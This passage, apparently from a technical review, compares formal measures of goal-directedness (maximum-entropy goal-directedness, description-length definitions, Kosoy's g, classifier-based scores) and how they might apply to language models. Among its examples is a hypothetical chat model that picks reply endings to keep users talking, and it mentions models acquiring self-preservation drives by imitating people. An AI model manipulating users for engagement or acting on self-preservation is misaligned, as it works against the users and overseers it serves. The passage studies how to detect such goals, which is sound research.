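The score towards the best goal found hardly changes, because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the reward the agent was optimal for. With a goal four squares long, that utility function scores 35.4 and the true reward scores 18.9. So the utility function with the highest score needn't be the one that produced the behaviour. With a goal of one square, the utility function found by the search scored 3.5 nats lower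 than the true reward. A network of that size should be able to represent the true reward, so the search probably failed to find the best utility function.

In the lower rows, ε is the share of moves that the agent makes at random. At ε = 0.1, the score towards the reward is only 2.4, far below the scores of the perfect policies. This is probably because a few slips near the cliff edge lose so many points that a much more random policy could have earned the same total, and MEG depends only on the total. The best goal found still scores 26.1, since the agent's movements remain easy to predict from *some* preference about where to be. At ε = 0.7 and above, both scores are so close to zero that their order means little.

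### Four targets for a language model

No published study appears to have computed MEG for a language model. *Introducing Project Telos*, an October 2025 announcement of a research project, cites the measure as an inspiration and expresses hope of extending such tests to complex language-model behaviour. The discussion below therefore relies on the definition, and any numbers in its examples are invented.

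The algorithms cannot run directly on text, because they assume a fixed set of states, known transitions between them, and utilities attached to those states. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) argues that this kind of analysis requires four inputs that no language environment supplies. For example, there is no fixed set of states, because the distinctions that matter between texts depend on the task. Size is also a problem, since with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the algorithms would have to work backwards through about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token replies. They can handle a single choice among a few kinds of reply, and the definition applies to any of these cases.

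Suppose first that the target is the prompt and the model's own text. If the model always outputs its most probable token, a utility function tailored to its behavior gives it the maximum score, 10.8 nats per token. Any other deterministic policy would get the same score, including one that outputs "the" forever.

Sampling at random does not solve the problem. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that every model that generates text token by token corresponds to a function that scores whole texts, and that this correspondence is a special case of the equation behind soft-optimal policies. A tailor-made reward can therefore fit a sampling model perfectly too. The model's MEG towards its own text is then the entropy of uniform random guessing minus the model's entropy, which measures how predictable the model is.

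A language model's score towards its prompt and text together is useful only as an upper limit on its score towards any later effect. The limit follows from the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, because everything the model does to the world passes through its text. It would rule out a strong goal of any kind in a model whose output is nearly random, but it rules out nothing in a deterministic model, where the limit is the maximum possible score.

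If the target is a fixed corpus, such as the text the model learned from, the score is zero because the model's output cannot change text that has already been written. This zero follows from the diagram and holds for every model, including one that wrote each reply to manipulate its reader. It therefore cannot prove the claim in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that a pre-trained language model is not goal-directed, because it "does not act to influence the environment towards a preferred state".

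In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a predictor on a fixed dataset, without letting the consequences of its released answers influence the training. They argue that such a predictor is very unlikely to steer the world, since nothing in the training rewards steering, but they don't conclude that its answers have no effects. Their design adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if the predicted risk of harm is too high, and they think that ordinary language models may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating people. Both concerns are about what happens after somebody reads the output, which a score for goal-directedness towards the corpus doesn't measure.

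A third possible target is a match between the model's guess and the actual next token. The model can't change that token, but its guess affects whether the two match, so the score can be positive. Suppose that, in the toy model's corpus, "The coin came up" is followed by "heads" 80% of the time and "tails" the rest. Printing "heads" then matches with probability 0.8 and printing "tails" with probability 0.2. If the model samples "heads" 80% of the time, its MEG towards matching is 0.19 nats. If it always prints "heads", its MEG is 0.69 nats. The model therefore scores as less directed towards prediction when its samples reflect the true odds than when it always prints "heads".

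The oddity goes away if we treat the stated probability as the decision instead of the printed token. This is arguably the better description, since the network outputs probabilities and a separate program draws the token. Suppose the toy model can report any of nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and its utility is the log-probability it gives the real outcome. The only optimal report is 0.8, so a model that always reports 0.8 scores the maximum, ln 9 = 2.20 nats. With 99 possible reports from 0.01 to 0.99, the same behaviour scores ln 99 = 4.60 nats. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends on how finely the observer divides the variables, as it does here.

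A well-trained base model would presumably score high on this target. That would not count against the *FAQ*'s claim that predictors are goal agnostic, because a preference for matching the next token concerns only which output follows which input. The target also does not exist when somebody uses the model, because a user's half-finished email has no true next token.

Safety researchers care most about the fourth target, an effect on the reader, and measuring it requires experiments. MacDermott and colleagues stress that observation alone is not enough to compute MEG, because the soft-optimal policy depends on what would happen after actions the system rarely takes.

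Suppose a company wants to know whether its chat model tries to keep people talking. It first sends users replies with one of three endings, chosen at random, and finds that 40% of users write back after a plain ending, 60% after a question and 70% after a teaser hinting at more to come. It then records how often the model chooses each ending on its own. If the model uses them 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, respectively, 65% of users write back. The best-fitting β is about 7.5, and MEG is 0.27 nats out of a possible 1.10. Another model, which uses them 20%, 50% and 30% of the time, scores 0.02 nats. It also favours some endings over others, but the goal of keeping people talking explains little of that pattern.

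Even the higher score could arise either because the model selects endings for their effect or because it imitates writers who did. MEG compares the goal only with chance, so the calculation leaves out the imitation rule that reversed the conclusion in the chess example. One way to distinguish the two explanations is to change the effect, for instance by telling the model that this user leaves whenever a reply ends in a teaser. MacDermott and colleagues expect that tests of this sort could distinguish real goals from spurious ones, but they leave such tests to future work.

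The score also depends on the set of prompts. A base model that plays a flatterer on some prompts and a harsh critic on others could score near zero towards the reader's approval overall, even though each persona scores high. MacDermott and colleagues also point out that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they differ in their first action and so end up in different situations. For example, two chat models might differ in little except that one opens with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry", but almost everything they write afterwards will differ as a result.

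### Instructions among the targets

A system that follows instructions has a goal that changes with its input. MacDermott and colleagues note that such a system's goal-directedness can be fully measured only if the target variables include the instruction.

Suppose a chat model controls a lamp. Half of its users ask for the lamp on, half ask for it off, and the model obeys 95% of the time. If the target is the lamp alone, a utility function can only rank on higher, rank off higher, or rank them equally. None of these predicts the model's behavior better than a coin flip, so MEG is zero. If the target is the lamp together with the instruction, a utility function can reward agreement between them, and the same model scores 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49 nats.

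The two scores correspond to the *FAQ*'s distinction between unconditional and conditional preferences. An evaluator testing the claim about goal agnosticism should leave the prompt out of the target, to see whether the model pushes the lamp one way regardless of what anyone asked. Including the prompt allows for goals that it sets, so an evaluator should include it when measuring how firmly a chat model pursues its users' requests.

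Including the whole prompt, however, allows overfitting again. A model that turned the lamp on whenever the prompt had an even number of words would get the maximum score, because a utility function could reward exactly that. It is safer to include only what the user asked for.

### Temperature

Users can usually set a language model's temperature, a number that controls how random its choice of tokens is. At temperature *t*, the sampling program raises each token's probability to the power 1/*t* and rescales the results to add up to 1. As the temperature rises, the tokens' probabilities approach equality, and as it falls to zero, the program approaches always choosing the most probable token (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026, *The Well-Tempered Classifier*).

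Changing the temperature has the same effect as changing β. For the toy model and the target of matching the coin, halving the temperature doubles β. MEG is 0.06 nats at a temperature of 2, 0.19 at 1, 0.47 at 0.5 and 0.69 at zero. Because MEG changes with temperature even when the weights stay the same, comparing a base model with a chat model means little unless both use the same temperature. Even then, if further training has made the chat model's probabilities more extreme, its score can rise as it would at a lower temperature.

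Lowering the temperature never makes a single choice less predictable, but Mattei and Loureiro show that it can make a whole text less predictable. Suppose that a model starts with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time, that A leads to any of 1,000 equally likely second words, and that B leads to only one. At a temperature of 1, the entropy of the two-word text is 4.8 nats. At 0.5, the model starts with A more often, so the entropy rises to 5.4 nats. The score towards the model's own text falls by the same amount, even though neither choice has become more random.

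*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) distinguishes the probabilities used for sampling from those that modern software for running language models reports, which are the raw probabilities before temperature is applied. Computing MEG from the reported probabilities would therefore score a different policy from the one users interacted with.

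### Empty grids, black holes and a second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard test the definition with altered versions of the mouse example. The first version has no cheese, so every route is equally good and wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese. They conclude that, under this definition, any agent is goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

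That follows from the verbal definition, on which a system is goal-directed if the goal predicts its behaviour well, but not from the formula, which gives zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote but reply that zero is also the highest score available in an empty grid, so all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. The equal scores are just as consistent with all of them being undirected. Still, the footnote has a point, because a mouse that searches the empty grid square by square surely wants something, and it also scores zero towards cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and add that a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. Putting cheese in the grid would allow different behaviours to score differently.

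In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it walks. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the zero-influence theorem covers this case, because one could draw the diagram with an arrow from the mouse's movement to its fate. The theorem's condition would then fail, but the score would still be zero, because the proof requires only that every policy yield the same expected utility. The score becomes positive if the target is instead the side from which the mouse falls in, because the mouse can affect that. Similarly, a language model would score zero for the goal of getting a reader to agree if that reader would agree with any answer.

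Their objection about granularity is harder to meet. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. If the cheese in every trial is yellow, "cheese" and "something yellow" get identical scores. More varied trials can separate those two, but MEG is also biased toward more specific goals. Adding a variable to the target can never lower the score, because every utility function over the smaller set is still available. This holds even when the target is narrowed to the system's own actions, where the score is meaningless. In CliffWorld, the narrow goal scores well above the true one. MEG can rank rival goals by how well they predict behavior, but the evaluator has to decide how specific a goal may be. David, the character who gave Linda a lukewarm reference, might want the promotion or might want Linda not to get it, and one story isn't enough to tell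 which.

In the last example, two mice move at the same moment, each observing the other's decision. The arrows now form a loop, which causal diagrams of this kind don't allow. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the game-theoretic methods for such cases become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious problem for working out what the two mice should do, but MEG only scores a policy the mouse already has. The observer can therefore treat the other mouse, including its reactions, as part of the environment. In a conversation, the turns come one after another, so the loop becomes a sequence. The score still holds for only one population of partners, so if users learn to ignore teasers, the company in the earlier example has to run its experiment again.

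MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might eventually show which variables its goals concern. Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical of this as well. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The networks were very simple, though, and methods that examine a network's activity rather than its raw weights might do better.

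Rajcic and Søgaard use these cases to argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. MacDermott and colleagues would agree with much of that, since they treat the score as evidence relative to chosen variables. But once the variables, the environment and the prompts are fixed, the score doesn't depend on the observer. Anyone who measures how well wanting cheese predicts the 80% mouse's behavior will get 0.19 nats. Neither the mouse nor a language model has a single score independent of those choices. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using these measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable settings.

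## Definitions based on description length

Maximum-entropy goal-directedness does not penalize complex goals, so a more detailed goal never scores lower. Another family of definitions takes into account the number of bits needed to describe the goal. Under these definitions, a system is goal-directed if "it pursues this goal" is a much shorter way to specify its behaviour than a list of everything it does.

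### Tables, goals and planners

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x. The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. Switching to another programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages, but that constant can be large. No algorithm can compute K(x) for every x. Any program that prints x gives an upper bound on K(x), but it is rarely possible to prove that no shorter program exists. Xu and Rivera use the sparsity of a reward as a practical stand-in for its simplicity.

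Suppose a robot moves through a maze of 100 by 100 squares whose map is already known. A lookup table that gives one of four moves for each square takes 2 bits per square, or 20,000 bits. If the robot always takes the shortest route to the exit, we can instead describe its behavior with a route-finding program, or planner, which might take 2,000 bits, plus the position of the exit, which takes 14. In a maze of 10 by 10 squares, the table would need only 200 bits and would be the better description. In a maze of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, the table needs 2 million bits, while the planner and exit position need 2,020. *SkillZip* (2026), which shortens written instructions for AI agents, applies the same principle that a shared explanation is worth having when defining it once and referring to it takes less text than repeating what it explains.

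Real robots make mistakes, and a two-part code allows for them. The first part describes a model, and the second describes the data using the model, with each item taking −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the smallest total length. As *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains, language models fit this scheme easily because their negative log-probabilities are already code lengths.

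If the robot departs from the best move in a random 10% of squares, recording the departures takes about 0.63 bits per square, or 6,300 bits. This brings the total to about 8,300 bits, still far below 20,000. The saving of 1.37 bits (0.95 nats) per square is the same kind of margin over chance that MEG measures, but this measure also counts the 2,014 bits needed to describe the goal and planner.

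The description lengths so far have not included the map. Including it adds 20,000 bits to record whether each square has a wall to its right and a wall below it. Even for the robot that never errs, the goal, planner and map then take about 22,000 bits together, which is longer than the plain table.

### Goals as short descriptions

An online essay, *Goals and short descriptions*, uses description length to distinguish agents with goals from agents without them. It writes a policy as RL(p(D)), where D is data about the environment, such as a map, p is a procedure that reads D and outputs a reward function, and RL is an ideal training process that finds the best policy for that reward. Any policy fits this form if the reward is contrived enough, so the distinction depends on the length of p. For a robot that leaves mazes, p only has to recognise the exit, and the same p works for bigger mazes.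 A reward that gives every square its own arbitrary value takes about as many bits to specify as a lookup table.

The essay starts from two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One searches through the possible continuations, and the other looks up each move in a table. Kolmogorov complexity cannot distinguish them because it depends only on behaviour. If the board grows or the winning condition changes, however, the search program still works, while the table needs new entries. The essay therefore considers rules that produce a policy for each of many environments.

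Description length is also a poor guide to how strongly a system pursues its goal. A quantilizer ranks the options by how well they serve a goal, then picks at random from the best few per cent. It takes almost no more bits to describe than a program that always picks the best option, although it pursues the goal less strongly.

A commenter objected that a policy of always choosing action A is extremely short, yet nobody would call it goal-directed. The essay's author agreed, mainly because such a policy does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. A commenter then suggested that the policy's goal is too local, since it concerns only the policy's own output, and that the idea of goals as short descriptions may apply only to goals about the world. The author doubted that such goals have to be about the world but agreed that locality is a useful distinction.

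Both conditions match intuition, but neither involves description length, and the discussion gives no formula for either. The locality condition serves the same purpose as excluding a system's own actions from the target variables in MEG.

### Scoring each goal separately

A proposal from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, scores each candidate goal instead of giving the system a single number. A goal is a rule that specifies which states to reach in each environment. A goal qualifies only if its Kolmogorov complexity is lower than the policy's. This excludes the goal "reach whatever states this policy reaches", because a program for that goal would have to contain the policy.

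Each qualifying goal receives four numbers between 0 and 1, which together make up its focus:

- Complexity rises with the length of the goal's shortest description.
- Generalisation is the share of starting points from which the policy reaches the goal, averaged over environments, with a deduction if random moves would soon reach it too.
- Efficiency compares the number of steps an optimal policy would take with the number this policy takes.
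- Explainability measures how close the policy's actions come to those favoured by a reasonably good policy trained for the goal.

A further number records how well a simple mechanical model predicts the same actions, much as Orseau and colleagues compare agents with devices.

Focus handles the policy that always chooses A well, since hardly any goal is shorter than that policy. However, a goal qualifies only if it is shorter than the policy, so a difference of one bit can decide the result, and changing the programming language can shift both lengths by far more than that. The explainability formula has a separate flaw. It divides the value lost by choosing a worse action by the value of the best action. If the two actions are worth 0 and 1, the loss is 100%, but adding 9 to both values cuts it to 10% without changing the preferences. Adding a constant to the utility function does not change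 MEG.

### Kosoy's *g*

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, asks how complex a policy would have to be to do as well as the one under study. A policy π has a score of at least *g* if there is some utility function U and some machine M such that

K(π′) ≥ K(U, M) + *g*

for every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as π's. The overall score is the highest that any choice of U and M allows:

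g(π) = max over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

U assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each complete history of observations and actions. M is a universal computer that fixes the prior, the beliefs about the environment used to calculate expected utility. Under this prior, environments with short programs on M are more likely. K(U, M) is the number of bits needed to specify the goal and the prior together. K(π′) is the length of a possible substitute for π, and the minimum is the length of the shortest substitute that does at least as well as π. An earlier version of the inequality counted the prior separately, by how far it diverges from a standard universal prior.

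The subtraction prevents tailor-made goals from scoring well. A utility function that rewards doing exactly what π does takes about as many bits to describe as π, so the difference is about zero. A short goal scores well only if no short policy achieves as much utility.

No computable policy π can score much more than its own complexity, because π is always one of the candidates for π′. Kosoy therefore interprets the score as "how many of the bits needed to describe π are contributing to its agency".

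Scores can be large because no program can find the best policy for a universal prior. If a planner of *c* bits could find the best policy for any goal and prior, K(π′) would never exceed K(U, M) by more than about *c*, and every score would be small. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, follows the best policy for a universal prior. It has an infinite score and cannot run on any computer. Real programs can only approximate it, and high scores belong to policies that no short program can match.

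### When a short description counts against a system

The robots in the maze show how far Kosoy's *g* can depart from the idea of goals as short descriptions. The lengths in the table are round figures, and none of them includes the map.

| Robot | Shortest description | Saving over a lookup table | Kosoy's *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always moves left, 10,000 squares | 10 bits | 2,000-fold | At most about 10 bits |
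| Heads for the exit, 10,000 squares | 2,014 bits | 10-fold | At most about 2,000 bits |
| Heads for the exit, 1 million squares | 2,020 bits | 990-fold | At most about 2,000 bits |
| Follows a random table, 10,000 squares | 20,000 bits | None | Probably near 0 |

Judged by compression, the robot that always moves left appears the most goal-directed, and the exit-seeking robot appears more goal-directed in the larger maze than in the smaller one. Under Kosoy's definition, the left-moving robot's maximum score is close to zero, and enlarging the maze doesn't raise the exit-seeking robot's maximum, because the same planner works in both mazes. The two approaches agree only on the random table.

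In a bounded variant of the definition, Kosoy replaces K with a measure that also includes the memory a program uses and the logarithm of its running time, each multiplied by a weight. Because of the logarithm, searching through all strings of *n* bits adds about as much to the measure as storing *n* bits. The goal of winning at chess has a short description and takes little computation to check, but playing perfectly requires either a long program or an enormous search. A perfect player can therefore score well, while the policy that always chooses A still cannot, which fits the intuition behind *Goals and short descriptions*.

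How well this works depends on how heavily the definition penalizes running time. A common estimate puts the number of possible chess games at 10¹²⁰. If each doubling of running time adds one bit to the score, searching them all adds only about 400 bits. Even with further bits for memory and for preparing the program, a perfect player would probably score no more than a few thousand bits.

A comment on *Goals and short descriptions* raises a related puzzle about which description length measures a chess player's complexity. Suppose 100 bytes of code recognise checkmate, 50,000 bytes train a chess program, and the resulting network takes a billion bytes. The player's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program may spend a year training the network and then run it. A measure that also counts computation could add a fixed number of bits for each doubling of running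 time. That number would have to be about 20 million for brute-force search to score the same as storing the network's 8 billion bits. Counting computation therefore reconciles the definitions only after somebody has chosen the number, and the player's behaviour doesn't determine it.

### Separating goals from planning errors

The definitions so far use an ideal planner, or at least a fixed one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let the planner vary. They split a policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the system's skill and bias. Any pair with p(R) = π fits the behaviour perfectly, so they ask whether choosing the simplest pair would recover the real goal.

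Three absurd pairs of planner and reward fit any policy π. In the first, the reward is always zero and the planner follows π whatever the reward is. In the second, the reward is for doing what π does, and the planner greedily maximizes it. The third reverses both signs, so doing what π does is penalized and the planner seeks out penalties.

These pairs are also nearly as simple as possible. The simplest pair that fits produces π when its planner is run on its reward, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the absurd pairs. In any language that can express those steps briefly, each absurd pair is at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also adds very little length, so a pair with reward R and a planner that maximizes its reward is about as complex as a pair with reward −R and a planner that minimizes its reward. MEG has the same ambiguity,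 since it gives equal scores to the mouse that reliably finds cheese and the mouse that reliably avoids it.

In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls in a hand of poker against Bob. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she is probably ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he holds the better hand. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action. Reading Alice's algorithm could show which goal she has, but only to someone who already knew what its variables stood for.

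Penalising slow programs doesn't help much. The planner with the empty goal runs as fast as π itself. A simple implementation of the greedy planner runs π once for each available action. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this adds less than 16 bits to a measure that counts the logarithm of running time, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe a shortcut that avoids most of that increase.

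The proof shows that the absurd pairs are about as simple as any other. The claim that the sensible pair is noticeably *more* complex is only a conjecture. The arguments for it are that human biases are intricate, that people disagree about what is rational, and that centuries of work have produced no simple way to infer goals from behaviour. These are good evidence that the sensible pair is complex, but much weaker evidence that a shorter explanation of the same behaviour exists, since a real goal and a flawed planner might be the shortest explanation of what people do. Even then, the sensible pair would be simpler by only a few bits, and its sign-reversed twin would remain a rival explanation.

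The theorem does not make prediction worse. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares the situation to two physical theories that make identical predictions, so no data will ever favour one over the other and a physicist can use either for prediction. The choice matters when someone wants to act on the goal, for instance by building a machine to help Alice get what she wants.

The theorem is also compatible with measures that fix the planner in advance. Orseau and colleagues assume ε-greedy agents, and MacDermott and colleagues assume soft-optimal ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, because no one can infer them from observation alone.

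Kosoy disputes their conclusion and argues that behaviour can reveal a utility function. The absurd pairs score poorly on *g*. If the goal is empty or penalises following π, every policy does at least as well as π, so the shortest policy that can replace it takes almost no bits to describe. If the goal rewards following π, describing the goal takes as many bits as describing the policy. But *g* can exclude these pairs only by assuming that agents maximise expected utility, which is an assumption about the planner. It is also unsettled whether a high score identifies a single goal. Kosoy's first conjecture that it does was false as stated, though other versions may hold.

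### What a base model's description may take for granted

For a language model, the free information matters even more than the map did in the maze. As an illustration, suppose that a base model has seven billion 16-bit weights, that its training code takes 50,000 bytes, including the random seed, and that a 100-character sentence is enough to prompt it to produce David, the colleague who spoils Linda's chances.

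| What the description can use for free | Base model | David |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a programming language | At most 112 billion bits | At most about 112 billion bits |
| The training text as well | At most 400,000 bits | At most about 401,000 bits |
| The trained model | Almost nothing | At most about 800 bits |

The training recipe is a short description of the model only if the training text does not count toward the length. If the model trained on two trillion tokens and each took 2 bits to store, the text would add 4 trillion bits, and writing down the weights would take fewer bits.

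By the standard of *Goals and short descriptions*, a description of 112 billion bits is very short compared with a lookup table, which would need about 10⁹⁴ entries just to cover every 20-token prompt. An untrained network with weights generated from a short seed has an even shorter description but prints gibberish, so compression alone cannot show that a base model has a goal. The obvious short description of the model, "continues text like its training data", concerns only its output, so the locality condition would exclude it.

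A short statement of a goal isn't enough to show goal-directedness either. A comment on *Consequentialists one way pattern traps*, an essay about agency, argues that one could probably find a fairly concise energy function, perhaps about as complex as the weights, such that minimising it amounts to running the network. This function would have the form of a utility function, but its terms would be weights and activations, and it would reveal little about what the model's personas want.

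Focus requires a goal to be simpler than the policy, which excludes almost no goals when the policy takes 112 billion bits to describe. Generalisation is more informative. As with MEG, a goal such as "the reader agrees" would probably score low across all prompts but could score high across prompts that set up a flattering character.

Kosoy's *g* for the base model can't exceed roughly 112 billion bits, and it is probably far lower. Many of those bits store facts about language and the world. If the prior does not make English likely, knowing English adds little expected utility. If someone chooses M to make English likely, M has to contain much of the same information, and K(U, M) rises along with K(π′). Showing that the score is high would require proving that no shorter policy does as well, which is infeasible for a model of this size.

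One of the explanations in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, an empty goal with a planner that follows the policy, is absurd for a person but plausible for a base model. It is almost exactly what a proponent of goal agnosticism would propose: the weights continue text, and the model as a whole has no goals. Simplicity cannot establish that this explanation is right, because one that rewards the model for printing each token it prints is about as short. The same problem affects personas. When a base model continues a beginner's chess game with a blunder, the simulated player may be trying to win but planning badly, or planning well in order to lose.

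When a description can use the model without counting the model's length, David is easy to describe as a goal plus a planner. "He wants the vice-president's job" might take 300 bits, and the model supplies everything else, including what a vice-president is and how jealous colleagues write references. But a character who answers every question with a remark about the weather takes no more bits than David, so the objection about always choosing A applies again. If all the lengths in Kosoy's *g* were measured this way, David would score at most about 800 bits, however cunning he was, because the cunning would come from the model.

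Without the model, David's goal is much harder to write down. *Agency is not a natural kind* argues that a utility function fitted to a person's actual behaviour would be at least about as complex as the human genome, and that base-model personas copy human psychology. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits before compression. On that view, "he wants the job" is an adequate summary only for a reader who already knows what people are like.

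If Marks and colleagues are right that further training mostly refines an existing character, a base model given a page-long description of the Assistant should need only slightly more bits per token than the chat model to encode the chat model's replies. Testing this is more practical than computing Kolmogorov complexity, because an experimenter can measure the difference from the two models' probabilities. The difference would show how much the further training added beyond the description, but not whether the addition was a goal.

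For any of these comparisons, evaluators should settle what the description may use before they see the results. Otherwise, an evaluator can make David look simple or complex by deciding afterwards whether the model counts toward the description's length. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) applies this rule in a different setting by fixing the description language and all background information before an agent chooses what to explore.

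## A classifier trained on sparse and dense objectives

Because nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, Xu and Rivera look for a measure that researchers can estimate by training a classifier. Like Kosoy's *g*, the measure favours policies that serve simple goals, but it uses a cruder notion of simplicity, in which a reward function is simple if it is zero almost everywhere. They also tried a version of it on a language model.

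### Three ways to draw a policy

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an environment with a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule for which state follows each action. A reward function gives a number to each state or to each move between states. Xu and Rivera draw policies in three ways:

- Uniform policy sampling picks an action at random for every state.
- Uniform reward sampling gives every state or move a random reward between −1 and 1, then picks a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for those rewards.
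- Uniform sparsity sampling does the same, but gives random rewards to only some states or moves and leaves the rest at or near zero.

They expect each method to produce more goal-directed policies than the one before it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a likelihood ratio, for example

G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy).

Some policies are optimal for many more reward functions than others, and those get a higher G.

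Suppose a robot lives in two rooms, A and B, and can stay or switch rooms at each step. It has four possible policies, so each has a probability of 1/4 under random policy sampling. Each room has a random reward, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The best policy is to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. The two rooms are equally likely to have the higher reward, so each of these two policies is best with probability 1/2, and its G is (1/2)/(1/4) = 2. "Always stay" and "always switch" are never best unless the rewards are equal, so their G is 0.

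Larger environments rule out this kind of counting. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, about a million, and a tiny change to one reward can change which of them is best. Xu and Rivera therefore generate equal numbers of policies by the two methods and train a classifier to predict which method produced each one. Let p be the probability it gives to "random reward". Since the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

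p = P(π | random reward) / [P(π | random reward) + P(π | random policy)].

Dividing p by 1 − p cancels the denominator and leaves

G(π) = p / (1 − p).

In the two-room world, a perfect classifier would give p = 2/3 to "stay in A, leave B", so G = (2/3) / (1/3) = 2, as before. A classifier that can't distinguish the two classes gives p = 0.5, so G = 1. Even the perfect classifier would label only 75% of policies correctly, because half of the random policies happen to be optimal.

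The classifier's comparison is like the one between agents and devices, except that its only devices are random policies, so a good imitator of goal-directed behaviour could score well.

### Ten states and a taxi

For the first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments, each with 10 states and 4 actions. Every state had at least one action that left the state unchanged, and each step of delay cut the value of a reward by 10%. They computed an optimal policy for a sparse reward in half of the environments and picked a random policy in the other half. The label "sparse" was loose, because the number of rewarded moves was random and averaged half of all moves. The classifiers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, were not given the rewards.

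The best predictor of the label was whether the policy stayed in the same state forever, followed by the number of exits from the states it visited and then how long it took to settle into a loop. Random policies stayed put more often, and optimal ones passed through states with more exits. That makes sense, since a random policy stays put in at least a quarter of states on average, while staying is optimal only where the reward is good. Xu and Rivera plot the accuracies without listing them, but they report that combining features raised accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.04 and that the neural network did not do significantly better than the logistic regression.

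The result depends on the kind of environment. When Xu and Rivera randomised the transitions and solved for 10,000 random rewards, no optimal policy appeared more than about three times. Optimal policies were spread almost as evenly as random ones, so a classifier would have little basis for telling the two apart.

A third version of G compares sparse rewards with full ones:

G(π) = P(π | sparse reward) / P(π | random reward).

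Xu and Rivera later adapted this version to language models, but in these small environments their classifiers could not separate the two groups. In an earlier account of the same experiment, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024) explain that the two sampling methods gave nearly equal results. The two-room world shows how this can happen. If only room A has a reward, the robot should go to A when the reward is positive and to B when it is negative. Each policy has a probability of 1/2, exactly as with full rewards, so G = 1.

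Separating the groups was easier in Taxi, a simulation with 500 states in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on rewards in 1% of states and 50 on rewards in every state, and a classifier learned to tell them apart. But the classifier failed a sanity check, because its rating stayed about the same when they changed 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and when they reversed every direction of travel. Xu and Rivera concluded that the classifier was probably tracking how often the taxi stayed where it was, and they call the Taxi results inconclusive.

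### Llama-2-7B and the number of graded tokens

This kind of sampling doesn't work for text, so the language-model experiment relies on an analogy. Xu and Rivera fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on worked solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. In the dense condition, the loss was the usual prediction error averaged over all tokens. In the sparse conditions, it was the prediction error on one or ten randomly chosen tokens. They then trained a classifier to tell from a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) whether the model had learned from one token or from all of them.

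The classifier was tested on further copies fine-tuned on a different dataset, Orca Math. It rated the one-token models as most likely to be sparse, the ten-token models next, and the all-token models last. A second classifier, trained only on ten-token and all-token models, also rated the one-token models as most likely to be sparse. Accuracy for the dense models exceeded 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and rose with further training steps.

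So activations carry information about how a model was trained that Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers couldn't get from raw weights, and this information transfers between two sets of maths problems. But each label applies to a whole set of weights, so David and a helpful assistant produced by the same model would get the same label. This version of G therefore isn't designed to compare personas. Xu and Rivera report no score for the base model.

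### Does a signal on every token prevent goals?

Xu and Rivera speculate that pretraining resembles a very dense reward, because it corrects the model on every token. If dense signals don't produce goal-directedness, developers could get a model that is highly capable, understands what people want and has no goals of its own to protect. They could later turn it into an agent with reinforcement learning or a prompt. The reward would not have to capture human values perfectly, since the model would already understand its instructions.

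*Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, an earlier essay by the same author as the *FAQ*, makes a similar argument. An agent that receives a reward only at the end of a long task must learn steps that serve a later goal, and many different goals could have produced the same successful steps. A predictor is scored on every output, so its training is compatible with far fewer goals. The essay concedes that this constrains behaviour much less on inputs unlike the training data, and it calls for experiments.

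The Llama experiment doesn't support the speculation that densely trained models are less goal-directed. Xu and Rivera labelled these models as the less goal-directed class before training the classifier, so a low score for dense training shows only that the classifier learned its labels. Supporting evidence would have to come from a separate sign of goal-directedness that was weaker in the dense models.

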